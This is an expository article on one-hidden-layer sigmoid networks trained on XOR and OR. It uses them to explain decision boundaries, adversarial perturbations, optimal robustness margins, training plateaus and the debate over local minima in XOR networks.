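# Small sigmoid networks trained on XOR and OR as a way to see adversarial geometry

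## What are XOR, OR and a one-hidden-layer sigmoid network?

XOR ("exclusive or") and OR are logical functions that take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1. A neural network needs only a few adjustable numbers to compute either function, and because it has just two inputs, one flat picture can show its output over the whole region of interest. Researchers use such networks to study adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, for instance, Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022) plotted their attack on a small XOR network before running it on images of handwritten digits.

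### The two functions and the straight line

XOR is 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. OR is 0 only when both inputs are 0.

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two functions disagree only in the last row. If the inputs are treated as coordinates, with x₁ running to the right and x₂ running upward, the four rows are the corners of a unit square. Under OR, the lower left corner (0,0) has the label 0 and the other three have the label 1. Under XOR, diagonally opposite corners have the same label, which is 0 for the lower left and upper right corners and 1 for the upper left and lower right.

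This matters because the simplest classifiers divide the plane with a straight line. Such a classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is a constant called the bias, and returns 1 if the result is positive and 0 if it is negative. For OR, setting both weights to 1 and the bias to −0.5 is enough. This gives the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, which separates (0,0), where the inputs sum to 0, from the other corners, where they sum to 1 or 2.

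No choice of weights and bias does the same for XOR. The three numbers would have to satisfy four inequalities at once:

- at (0,1), output 1: w₂ + b > 0
- at (1,0), output 1: w₁ + b > 0
- at (0,0), output 0: b < 0
- at (1,1), output 0: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two conditions for output 1 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two for output 0 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. The same expression cannot be both positive and negative, so no such line exists.

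The contradiction also appears at the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), where the weighted sum is half of w₁ + w₂ + 2b. The centre is midway between the two corners with label 1 and also midway between the two with label 0, so the weighted sum there would have to be both positive and negative. The online textbook chapter *The XOR Problem* gives a similar proof and states that a straight line can separate 14 of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, all except XOR and its opposite.

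Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, wrote down the four conditions for that opposite function, remarked that it is "easy enough to deduce the contradiction", and then gave an argument that carries over to larger problems. The same argument works for XOR. Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves XOR unchanged, so if some pair of weights worked, the swapped pair would work too, and so would their average, in which both weights are equal. The classifier would then depend only on how many inputs are 1. Its weighted sum would have to be negative for a count of 0, positive for 1 and negative again for 2, which is impossible because the sum changes by the same amount each time the count goes up by 1. In Minsky and Papert's terms, OR has order 1 because a weighted sum of single inputs is enough, while XOR has order 2 because it needs some term that depends on both inputs together. The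 product x₁x₂ is one such term, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals XOR at all four corners.

### The network

A network with a hidden layer gets around the obstacle by computing several weighted sums of the inputs and then combining the results. Its formula is

N(x) = σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

Here x is the pair of inputs (x₁, x₂). W₁ is a table of weights with one column for each input and one row for each hidden unit (a unit that is neither an input nor an output). The list b₁ holds one bias per hidden unit. W₂ is a row of weights, one for each hidden unit, and b₂ is the output unit's bias.

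The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), a smooth function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 when a is large and negative, exactly 0.5 when a is 0, and close to 1 when a is large and positive. Its slope is σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), which peaks at one quarter when a is 0 and falls towards 0 on both sides. When σ is applied to a list, as in the inner part of the formula, it acts on each entry separately. The inner σ is necessary because without it the network would take a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is another weighted sum, and could again only separate the inputs with a straight line.

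With two hidden units, the network has six weights (four in W₁ and two in W₂) and three biases (two in b₁ and one in b₂), for a total of nine parameters. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (Yang, Arora and Bachmann, 2025) studies this network on XOR. Each additional hidden unit adds two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, so a network with h hidden units has 4h + 1 parameters. The widest network in the paper has 18 hidden units and 73 parameters.

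### How two soft lines make XOR

A single hidden unit computes h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). Its value is 0.5 along the line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0, rising towards 1 on one side and falling towards 0 on the other. The ratio of the weights sets the direction of the line, and the bias shifts it. Larger weights make the transition across the line sharper. With both weights at 10, h goes from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of about 0.31. With both weights at 1, the same change takes a distance of 3.1, more than twice the diagonal of the square, so h changes only gradually across the square.

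The textbook chapter *Breaking Through* has a construction of XOR with hard steps in place of sigmoids. One hidden unit computes OR, using the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5. The other computes NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1, using the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. The output unit returns 1 when both hidden units do, and that happens only in the band between the lines. To turn this into a sigmoid network, one can multiply every weight and bias by ten:

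- h₁ = σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 5)
- h₂ = σ(−10x₁ − 10x₂ + 15)
- N = σ(10h₁ + 10h₂ − 15)

| Corner | h₁ | h₂ | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| (0,1) | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| (1,0) | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| (1,1) | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The output unit receives only h₁ and h₂, and it separates the two labels with the straight line h₁ + h₂ = 1.5 in those coordinates. A straight line is enough because the hidden layer maps both corners with label 1 close to (1, 1) and the corners with label 0 close to (0, 1) and (1, 0), on the other side of the line.

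Two lines can also separate the XOR classes in another arrangement, where one hidden unit cuts off the corner (0,1), the other cuts off (1,0), and the output unit computes OR. Yang and colleagues list weights from several training runs, which include both arrangements. In one solution, the two hidden lines are almost parallel, at about x₁ + x₂ = 0.39 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.49. In another, each hidden unit is active at just one of the corners with label 1. Both networks reproduce the truth table, but calculating N at the centre of the square from their weights gives class 1 for the first and class 0 for the second. The four training points don't determine which class is correct there.

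One hidden unit is too few for XOR. The network's output always rises or always falls as that unit's weighted sum grows, so the boundary between the two classes is a single straight line, which is enough for OR but not for XOR. Yang and colleagues made several long training runs on XOR with one hidden unit and never obtained a solution.

### The perceptron and backpropagation

The straight-line classifier is a simple form of the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, with a rule that finds suitable weights whenever they exist. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, set out mathematically what such machines cannot compute. The book's main cases were parity, which extends XOR to many inputs by testing whether the number of 1s is odd, and whether a drawn figure is connected. XOR itself was a minor case that they had settled two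 years earlier. They knew that hidden units remove the obstacle in principle, but nobody had an equally dependable rule for training those units, and they recorded an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, answered with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight should change. Paul Werbos had described the method in a 1974 thesis that drew little notice. XOR was their first demonstration. They trained networks on it hundreds of times, some with two hidden units as above and some with a single hidden unit plus direct links from the inputs to the output. One of the networks with direct links found a solution after 558 sweeps through the four patterns. They concluded that the pessimism of 1969 about multilayer machines "was misplaced".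 Their report became a book chapter in 1986. Their shorter *Nature* article on backpropagation that year, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, uses mirror symmetry and family trees as its examples instead of XOR.

### Boundary, gradient and attack

A network's output is a number between 0 and 1, and the usual rule is to predict class 1 when it exceeds 0.5. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes, which here means N(x) = 0.5. In the hand-made network above, the boundary is two parallel lines very close to x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. When the hidden units' lines are not parallel, the boundary generally bends because both activations vary along it.

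The gradient with respect to the input at a point is the pair of slopes g₁ = ∂N/∂x₁ and g₂ = ∂N/∂x₂. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as that input alone increases and the weights stay fixed. Training uses a different gradient, which measures how the error changes with the weights while the inputs stay fixed. The input gradient points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. A small move δ = (δ₁, δ₂) changes the output by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂.

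An attacker tries to change the predicted class by moving the input. Starting at (0,0), which has the XOR label 0, the attacker looks for a nearby point where N is above 0.5. Such a point is an adversarial example if we assume that it keeps the label of the starting corner. This assumption is a convention, because the truth table covers only the corners, and it is sensible only for small moves.

The budget, usually written ε, is the largest move the attacker may make. Tron and colleagues compare it to the smallest change that a sensor, such as the human eye, can detect. They look for the move within the budget that disturbs the output most, even if it doesn't change the class. Other researchers look for the smallest move that changes the class.

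The size of a move (δ₁, δ₂) depends on how it is measured. The Euclidean length is the straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂²), and the moves within a given limit fill a disc around the starting point. The largest-coordinate measure is the bigger of |δ₁| and |δ₂|, and the moves within a limit fill a square. Suppose the boundary near (0,0) is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5. By either measure, the smallest move from (0,0) to this line ends at (0.25, 0.25). That move has a Euclidean length of about 0.354 but a largest coordinate of 0.25, so an attacker with a limit of 0.3 can reach the boundary under the largest-coordinate measure but not under the Euclidean one.

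The best direction also depends on the measure. For small Euclidean budgets, the attacker should move along the gradient to raise the output or against it to lower the output, which changes the output by about ε√(g₁² + g₂²). Under the largest-coordinate measure, the attacker should change both inputs by the full ε, each in whichever direction helps, for a change of about ε(|g₁| + |g₂|). The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers, uses this idea. In the plane, the two measures of the same move differ by at most a factor of √2, about 1.41. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 784 inputs, the factor can reach 28.

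## Why study adversarial examples on a function with only four inputs?

Researchers train networks on XOR to study how they classify the input plane beyond the four points in the truth table. The table already computes XOR perfectly, but it assigns no labels to the rest of the plane, where a network still predicts a class at every point. Researchers can examine the whole plane and work out in advance how robust a classifier could be.

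### What the small case makes possible

Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, calculated the output of their trained networks at about 18,000 points, varying each input from −0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.015. A computer can do this almost instantly. A similar scan of 28 by 28 pixel images is infeasible because, even with only two possible values per pixel, the number of possible images has 237 digits.

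Researchers see only part of an image network's decision boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) explain that projecting the whole input space onto a flat picture puts different inputs on the same spot, changes distances, and makes it impossible to recover the inputs from the picture. They cut flat slices through the space instead. A slice keeps the true distances, but it covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions of the small colour images they used, and they followed the boundary along at most 50 directions per image. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) say that relying on slices and two-dimensional tasks is perhaps the most important limitation of their work. XOR and OR have only two input variables, so a single slice covers the whole space, but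 they can't show effects that depend on having many input variables.

XOR is also the smallest function that needs a bent or broken boundary, since a single threshold is enough for every function of one binary input. Its four input points don't determine the boundary's exact shape. *Efficient Vectorized Backpropagation Algorithms for Training Feedforward Networks Composed of Quadratic Neurons* (2023) trains a single unit on XOR, with the squares and the product of the inputs included in the unit's weighted sum. The boundary became a hyperbola when training started from random quadratic weights and an ellipse when it started from the weights that give x₁² + x₂². XOR is the two-input case of parity, so adding inputs makes the task harder. *Adaptive learning by extremal dynamics and negative feedback*, which calls XOR a litmus test for neural networks, goes on to test parity with up to six inputs.

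OR serves as a control because it suits the same network but needs only a straight line to separate its two classes. If an effect shows up for XOR and not for OR, XOR's bent boundary is a likely cause. Tron and colleagues used OR this way when they drew the curves along which a network's output stays constant.

Mehta and colleagues needed a dataset whose classes a straight line could not separate and that a known network with few parameters could fit completely. They wanted few parameters so that they could find nearly every set of weights at which training can come to rest. None of the public datasets they considered, including the MNIST images of handwritten digits, met these requirements, but XOR did. These properties also help in studying adversarial examples, because a researcher can rule out that the network was too small to fit its data and can compare the sensitivity of one training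 outcome with that of another.

Another advantage of sigmoid units is that their slope exists everywhere and changes smoothly, so the chain rule gives the exact gradient and curvature of the network's output at any point. Tron and colleagues compute the gradient with automatic differentiation, a standard feature of training software that applies the chain rule to each step of a calculation. Many image networks instead use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input when positive and 0 otherwise. Before its final output function, such a network is made of flat pieces, with no curvature inside a piece and no defined slope where two pieces meet. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues had to replace the ReLUs in an image network with a smooth alternative to apply their geometric method directly. The network's accuracy stayed about the same, at 92%.

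### What counts as misclassified between the corners

If inputs can only be 0 or 1, a classifier that gets all four XOR input pairs right has no adversarial examples, because any attack produces another pair that it classifies correctly. The smallest possible change flips one input, which also flips the correct answer. Adversarial examples become possible once inputs can take values between 0 and 1, and someone then has to decide which answers are correct there.

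Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. All of them look at the prediction at the new point, but they compare it with different things:

- the correct label of the new point
- the correct label of the starting point
- the network's prediction at the starting point

The definitions agree if the network was right at the starting point and the move is too small to change the correct label. Otherwise they can differ, and Diochnos and colleagues prefer the definition that compares the network's output with the correct label of the new point, because only that one guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake. For XOR, this comparison requires a rule that labels the whole plane, and researchers have used more than one.

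One rule is to round each coordinate at 1/2 and apply XOR to the result, which divides the unit square into four smaller squares, each with the label of its corner. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) define their tasks similarly in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*. In their XOR experiments, each input is an angle that counts as 1 on one half of the circle and 0 on the other, and the network has to learn the XOR of the two values.

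Mehta and colleagues reasoned that a stable network should output 0 when the two inputs are similar, so they set the desired label to 0 wherever |x₁ − x₂| is at most 0.5 and to 1 everywhere else. In the unit square, label 1 then covers only two triangles, at the corners (0,1) and (1,0), which together make up a quarter of the area. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 before applying XOR gives label 1 to half of the area, including both triangles, so the two rules disagree over a quarter of the square.

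Without using labels, Tron and colleagues measure the fooling rate, which is the share of attacked points where the attack changes the network's own prediction.

A single move is enough to show that the three conventions differ. Suppose an attacker starts at (0.6, 0.6) and moves to (0.4, 0.6), a distance of 0.2. At the new point, rounding gives the label 1, while the rule of Mehta and colleagues gives 0 because the inputs differ by only 0.2. The table shows the results for three networks that all classify the four corners correctly.

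| Network's boundary | Prediction before and after | Rounding | Label 0 if \|x₁ − x₂\| ≤ 0.5 | Change of own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5 | 0, then 1 | correct | misclassified | fooled |
| x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 | 1, then 1 | correct | misclassified | not fooled |
| x₁ − x₂ = 0.5 and x₂ − x₁ = 0.5 | 0, then 0 | misclassified | correct | not fooled |

The network in the top row follows the rounding rule exactly, yet the attack still counts as having fooled it. This matters when attacks start from random points, as they do in the XOR experiments of Tron and colleagues. An attacker who has a Euclidean budget of 0.1 and always finds the nearest boundary can fool this network from every point within 0.1 of either line. Those points make up 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the unit square, so the fooling rate is 36% even though the network never makes a mistake by the rounding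 rule. Fooling rates are a fair way to compare two attacks on one network, but a high rate doesn't show that the network is wrong.

The disagreement disappears if attacks start far enough from the disputed areas. Around each corner, the rounding label stays the same for all moves shorter than 0.5, and the label of Mehta and colleagues stays the same for all moves shorter than about 0.354. All of these conventions therefore agree on whether an attack succeeds if it starts from a correctly classified corner and its Euclidean budget is below 0.354. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) uses the same safeguard in a larger dataset. It places XOR's dividing lines on the axes, spreads data points over the four quadrants and keeps every point more than a distance λ from both axes, so an attack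 with a budget no larger than λ can't change the true label.

### The widest possible margins for XOR

The margin of a correctly classified point is its distance to the decision boundary, so an attack that moves the point by less than its margin can't change its class. How large can the margins at the four corners be?

Neighbouring corners of the square have different XOR labels and are 1 apart. A classifier that labels both (0,0) and (0,1) correctly must change its prediction somewhere on the side between them. If the change is at distance t from (0,0), it is 1 − t from (0,1), and the smaller of these distances is at most 0.5. A margin above 0.5 at one corner therefore means margins below 0.5 at its neighbours, so no classifier can guarantee more than 0.5 at every corner.

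The rounding rule reaches this limit because its boundary is a cross formed by the lines x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5, and each corner is exactly 0.5 from both lines. The formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which equals XOR at the corners, equals 0.5 everywhere on this cross and nowhere else.

This is a special case of a theorem by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. If points from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on all of them and stays correct under every move shorter than r. Their proof constructs it. For XOR, 2r is 1, and the construction becomes

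f(x) = d₀(x) − d₁(x)

where d₀ is the distance from x to the nearest corner with label 0, and d₁ the distance to the nearest corner with label 1. The classifier predicts 1 when f is positive and 0 when it is negative, which amounts to taking the label of the nearest corner, and rounding does the same. At the corners, f is either 1 or −1. A move of length t changes each distance by at most t, so it changes f by at most 2t, and f can't reach 0 until t is 0.5.

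Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues also measured four image datasets and found that the classes are well separated there too, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart by the largest-coordinate measure, about seven times the usual budget of 0.031. For XOR, as for these datasets, a robust classifier exists, and the open question is whether training finds it.

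Budgets above 0.5 cause a different problem because the discs around neighbouring corners overlap, and no classifier can give a point in the overlap both labels. With a budget of 1, an attacker can move from (0,0) to (0,1), where the correct answer would count as an error if the starting label still applied. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, avoid this by limiting the attacker to points closer to the starting point than to any other data point. An attacker starting from (0,0) must then keep both coordinates below 0.5. They prove that under this restriction, with no other limit on the budget, the most robust classifier on the training data is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every input the label of the closest training point.

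The best boundary also depends on how one measures distance. Suppose a classifier predicts 0 within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from (0,0) or (1,1), and 1 everywhere else. Its boundary consists of circular arcs instead of a cross, but all four Euclidean margins are still 0.5. If distance is instead the largest change in either coordinate, the margin at (0,0) is only about 0.354, because moving both coordinates by that amount reaches the arc. The cross still has margins of 0.5 under this measure. According to *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), no single model can in general be robust under all measures of distance. The XOR corners are an easy case because the cross is optimal under both measures used here.

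A band between two parallel lines gives a smaller margin than the cross. The lines x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 give every corner a margin of 0.354, or 0.25 by the largest-coordinate measure. Tilting the band doesn't increase the margin. If the direction across it is (a, b), with a and b positive and a² + b² = 1, the corners lie at positions 0, a, b and a + b along that direction. The gap between the two classes is the smaller of a and b, and the margin is at most half that gap. The best choice is a = b, which gives 0.354. Bands along the other diagonal have the same limit, and they include the boundary that Mehta and colleagues treat as ideal.

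Two hidden units can easily make a band, as the hand-made network showed, but the cross is harder. If one unit takes a hard step at x₁ = 0.5 and the other at x₂ = 0.5, their outputs are the rounded inputs, and the output unit would have to solve XOR with a single straight line, which is impossible. Brandon and colleagues point out that a network with two hidden layers can round the inputs in one layer and compute the logic function in the next, while a network with one hidden layer must do both at once. A network large enough to fit the four corners may therefore still be too small for the best margins.

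### OR also needs a bend

OR has its own version of this problem, even though a straight line separates its classes. Suppose a line has (0,1) and (1,0) at least a distance m away on one side and (0,0) at least m away on the other. The centre of the square is midway between (0,1) and (1,0), so it is also at least m from the line, on their side. The centre is therefore at least 2m from (0,0). That distance is 0.707, so m is at most 0.354. The line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 reaches this limit at the three nearest corners, while (1,1) is 1.06 away. If distance is measured by the largest change in any one coordinate, the same argument limits m to 0.25.

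An L-shaped boundary does better. If the classifier predicts 0 only where both coordinates are below 0.5, the margin is 0.5 at (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and 0.707 at (1,1). This is again the nearest-neighbour boundary. The best straight line for OR has the same smallest margin as the best band for XOR. If the two networks learn that line and that band, any difference in how attacks behave on them doesn't come from the smallest margin.

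*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) illustrates the general idea with points that a straight line can separate. When each point is replaced by a square containing every position an attacker may move it to, the line cuts through some of the squares, and only a much more complicated boundary keeps the classes apart. This happens for OR when the most an attacker can change each coordinate is between 0.25 and 0.5. No straight line can then separate the squares, but the L-shaped boundary still does.

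Ordinary training does not directly push a network to add the bend, since the straight line already classifies all four corners correctly. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) compares three ReLU networks of different widths and depths with a nearest-neighbour classifier. All three networks learned boundaries much simpler than robustness requires, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was far more robust.

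## How are these networks set up and trained?

A network for XOR or OR needs only a few lines of code, but writing them involves about ten design choices, which researchers have made differently. The table compares four studies. Tron and colleagues studied adversarial attacks, Mehta and colleagues searched for the end points of training, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured how the hidden layer stretches and shrinks the input plane, and Yang and colleagues followed the training process.

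| | Tron and colleagues | Zavatone-Veth and colleagues | Mehta and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input coding | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Training data | random points in the unit square | four corners | four corners | four corners, in random batches of four |
| Hidden units | 8 | 2, 10, 100, 250 and 500 | 1 to 6 | 2, with up to 18 for comparison |
| Hidden activation | sigmoid | sigmoid | tanh | sigmoid |
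| Output | one sigmoid unit | two units | two units with softmax | one sigmoid unit |
| Loss | not stated | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | squared error |
| Weight penalty | not stated | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁶ | none |
| Step size | not stated | 0.02, momentum 0.9 | none (direct search for minima) | 0.1 in the main run |
| Length | until convergence | 2,000 epochs | until the search settles | about 70,000 epochs before the loss drops |

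Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. Squared error is the average of (N(x) − y)² over the training points, where N(x) is the network's output and y is the correct label. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A weight penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss to keep the weights small. The step size sets how far the weights move in each update, and momentum carries part of one update over into the next. An epoch is normally one pass through the training data.

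### Different formulas, same functions

Some of the differences in the table do not affect which functions a network can represent. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a stretched and shifted sigmoid:

tanh(a) = (e^a − e^(−a)) / (e^a + e^(−a)) = 2 / (1 + e^(−2a)) − 1 = 2σ(2a) − 1

A tanh unit with outgoing weight v adds v·tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) = 2v·σ(2w₁x₁ + 2w₂x₂ + 2b) − v to the output unit's weighted sum. A sigmoid unit can replace it without changing that sum if one doubles the incoming weights, the bias and the outgoing weight, and subtracts v from the output unit's bias.

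A network with two softmax outputs is equivalent to one with a single sigmoid output. For outputs y₀ and y₁, softmax gives class 1 the probability e^(y₁) / (e^(y₀) + e^(y₁)), which equals σ(y₁ − y₀), so a single sigmoid unit whose input is y₁ − y₀ gives the same result. Changing the input coding from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 replaces each input x with 2x − 1, and adjusting the first layer's weights and biases can undo this.

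The two input codings, 0/1 and −1/+1, can still lead to different trained functions, because training updates the weights rather than the function directly. With 0/1 inputs, the corner (0,0) contributes nothing to the first-layer weight updates because both inputs are zero, whereas every corner contributes with −1/+1 inputs. If a hidden unit has zero bias, its dividing line passes through the corner (0,0) in the 0/1 coding and through the centre of the square in the −1/+1 coding. A weight penalty also differs between the codings, because the same function needs different weights in each. The −1/+1 square has sides of length 2 instead of 1, so margins and perturbation budgets measured on it have to be halved for comparison with results on the unit square.

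### Corners or random points

The training data affects the geometry more than any of these choices. If a network is trained only on the four corners, the loss depends only on its output at those points, and where the boundary falls between them depends on the starting weights and the training method. Random points also need labels, which determine where the boundary should go. Tron and colleagues define XOR only at the corners, so anyone who repeats their experiment has to choose a labelling rule. If the rule is to round each coordinate to 0 or 1 and then apply XOR, the correct boundary is the cross.

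Random points also remove the gap between the classes. Among 1,000 random points, about four will lie within 0.001 of the cross. The network can classify these confidently only if its output changes very steeply there. Training on random points therefore tends to produce a steep boundary in a predictable place, while training on corners determines neither the boundary's location nor its steepness.

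A network with two hidden units can compute XOR at the four corners of the unit square, but it cannot match the rounding rule (round each input, then apply XOR) over the whole square. Suppose it predicts 1 in the band where x₁ + x₂ lies between c and 2 − c. For c between 0.5 and 1, its labels differ from the rounding rule's on a share (1 − c)² + 2(c − 0.5)² of the square. This share is smallest at c = 2/3, where it is one sixth, so the best such band is right on about 83% of random points. Its edges are 0.236 from the corners with label 1, compared with 0.354 for the band with the widest margins. Fitting the square better can therefore make those two corners easier to attack, unless the network has enough units to approximate the rounding rule's cross-shaped boundary.

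A network can learn XOR even without a gap between the classes. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) describes a network trained on random inputs with 600 coordinates. The label is an XOR of two directions, and points can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. During training, the hidden units gradually lined up with the four directions that matter, and the boundary sharpened. Training also succeeded with other input distributions that were symmetric with respect to those directions. However, vdkann's *Local minima in Multilayered Neural Networks* lists XOR with a fifth training point, the centre of the square with label 0, among cases where training can settle on a poor solution. It reproduces this example from Bianchini and Gori.

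### A long plateau, then a sudden drop

Yang and colleagues started all nine parameters of their two-unit network at random values between 0 and 0.1. With such small weights, the output is close to 0.5 at every corner and the loss is close to 0.5² = 0.25. The loss stayed near that value for tens of thousands of epochs, fell sharply after about 70,000, and then declined slowly.

A short calculation shows why the start is so slow. Let a be the output unit's weighted sum before the final sigmoid, and consider

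S = a(0,1) + a(1,0) − a(0,0) − a(1,1)

A network that classifies all four XOR corners correctly must have a positive S, whereas a straight-line classifier always has S = 0. When the weights are small, a hidden unit with incoming weights w₁ and w₂, bias b and outgoing weight v contributes about v·w₁w₂·(b + (w₁ + w₂)/2)/8 to S. If all four numbers are 0.05, this is roughly 0.0000016. To output 0.9 and 0.1 at the right corners, the network needs an S of about 8.8. The part of the function that distinguishes XOR from a straight line therefore starts near zero, and so does the gradient that would strengthen it. OR does not have this problem, because each input alone is correlated with the label.

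The two hidden units begin with similar weights and behave almost like a single unit, which cannot solve XOR. In the run that Yang and colleagues describe, one unit's incoming weights changed first, then its outgoing weight and bias, then the other parameters. The outputs of the two hidden units grew further apart, and the network's output began to approach the correct value at three of the four input corners. At (1,1), it moved away from the correct value before turning back.

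Epoch counts from different papers are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues filled each batch by drawing four cases at random with repetition, so only about 9% of their epochs included all four corners. They obtained solutions with step sizes from 0.002 to 17.484, in tests of up to five million epochs. Adam, a common training method that adapts the step size for each parameter, went through the same sequence faster. *A non-linear learning & classification algorithm that achieves full training accuracy* (2014) reports convergence after only 32 epochs for a network with two hidden tanh units, also at a step size of 0.1. Its inputs and targets were −1 and +1. If all the hidden unit's parameters are equal and small, tanh units with these inputs and targets make the initial S about 32 times larger than sigmoid units with inputs of 0 and 1 do. This helps to explain the difference, although the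 starting weights matter too.

### Why the weights never settle

After the drop, the loss in the two-unit network fell roughly in proportion to 1/epochs, and the weights and biases kept drifting in the same directions. This happens because the output sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. An error of 0.01 at a corner requires a weighted sum of about 4.6 on the correct side of zero, an error of 0.001 requires about 6.9, and an error of zero would require an infinite sum. The hidden units' outputs stay between 0 and 1, so the output unit's weights have to grow without limit for the error to approach zero.

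The loss falls approximately as 1/epochs because the sigmoid's error shrinks exponentially as the weighted sum grows. If the weighted sum at a corner has size a on the correct side, the error is about e^(−a) and the squared error L is about e^(−2a). The slope of L with respect to a is then proportional to L, so gradient descent increases a at a rate proportional to ηL, where η is the step size. L therefore falls at a rate proportional to ηL², which gives L ≈ 1/(kηt) after t epochs, with k treated as a constant. The step size changes the loss at a given time but not the power of t. Yang and colleagues also found that the power did not depend on the step size. It was about 1.0 for two hidden units and 1.2 for eighteen. By this estimate, training ten times as long adds about 1.15 to a.

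This slow growth of the weights affects any measurement of sensitivity. Doubling the output unit's weights and bias leaves the decision boundary where it was but doubles the output's gradient there. Two networks with the same boundary can therefore have different gradients just because one trained for longer.

Two common methods let training converge to finite weights. The first is to use less extreme targets. With targets of 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted sum only has to reach −2.197 or 2.197, so finite weights can fit the data exactly. The second is to penalize large weights, which stops their growth once the added penalty would outweigh the improvement in fit. In the six-unit networks of Mehta and colleagues, a penalty of 10⁻² held the probabilities of the correct labels between 0.85 and 0.91 at the solutions they found. With penalties of 10⁻³ or less, the probabilities were at least 0.99.

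The loss function matters most when the network is confidently wrong. If the output is 0.99 when the label is 0, the slope of the squared error with respect to the weighted sum is only about 0.02, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. The slope of cross-entropy is 0.99, about fifty times as large. Training with squared error can therefore leave a badly misclassified corner almost uncorrected.

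### Does XOR have local minima?

Yang and colleagues also saw training fail. In one test, they fixed seven of the nine parameters at the values of a known solution and trained only the other two. The network reached the solution quickly from one starting point, but from another nearby it was still stuck at a loss just below 0.5 after millions of epochs. Fixing seven parameters may create a trap that would not exist if all nine could change. Researchers in the 1990s disagreed about whether the full error surface of XOR contains traps.

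Training can get stuck at a local minimum, a set of weights where the error is above zero and no small change reduces it. Lisboa and Perantonis argued in 1991, partly from numerical simulations, that XOR networks have local minima. In *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers proved that there are none in what they called the simplest XOR network, which has one hidden unit plus direct links from the inputs to the output. With targets of 0.1 and 0.9, its error is zero on a three-dimensional region of its seven-dimensional weight space. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, from which the error falls in some directions and rises in others.

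Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers started training at one of these saddle points, where all weights are zero. When they updated the weights only after all four corners, the weights stayed at zero because the four gradients cancelled. Updating after each corner let the network leave the saddle point and reach a solution.

The usual XOR network, with two hidden units and no direct links, has no local minima at finite weights. From every finite set of weights, a path of steadily decreasing error leads to a solution. Hamey, in *XOR has no local minima*, proved that no local minima exist by examining the paths by which training might escape from a supposed minimum. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, described whole regions of local minima, but these occur where one or both hidden units are saturated, with outputs of exactly 0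 or 1, for at least two of the corners. A sigmoid reaches those values only with infinite weights, so the two results are compatible. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, also interpreted the proofs as showing that the points Lisboa and Perantonis had taken for local minima lie at infinity.

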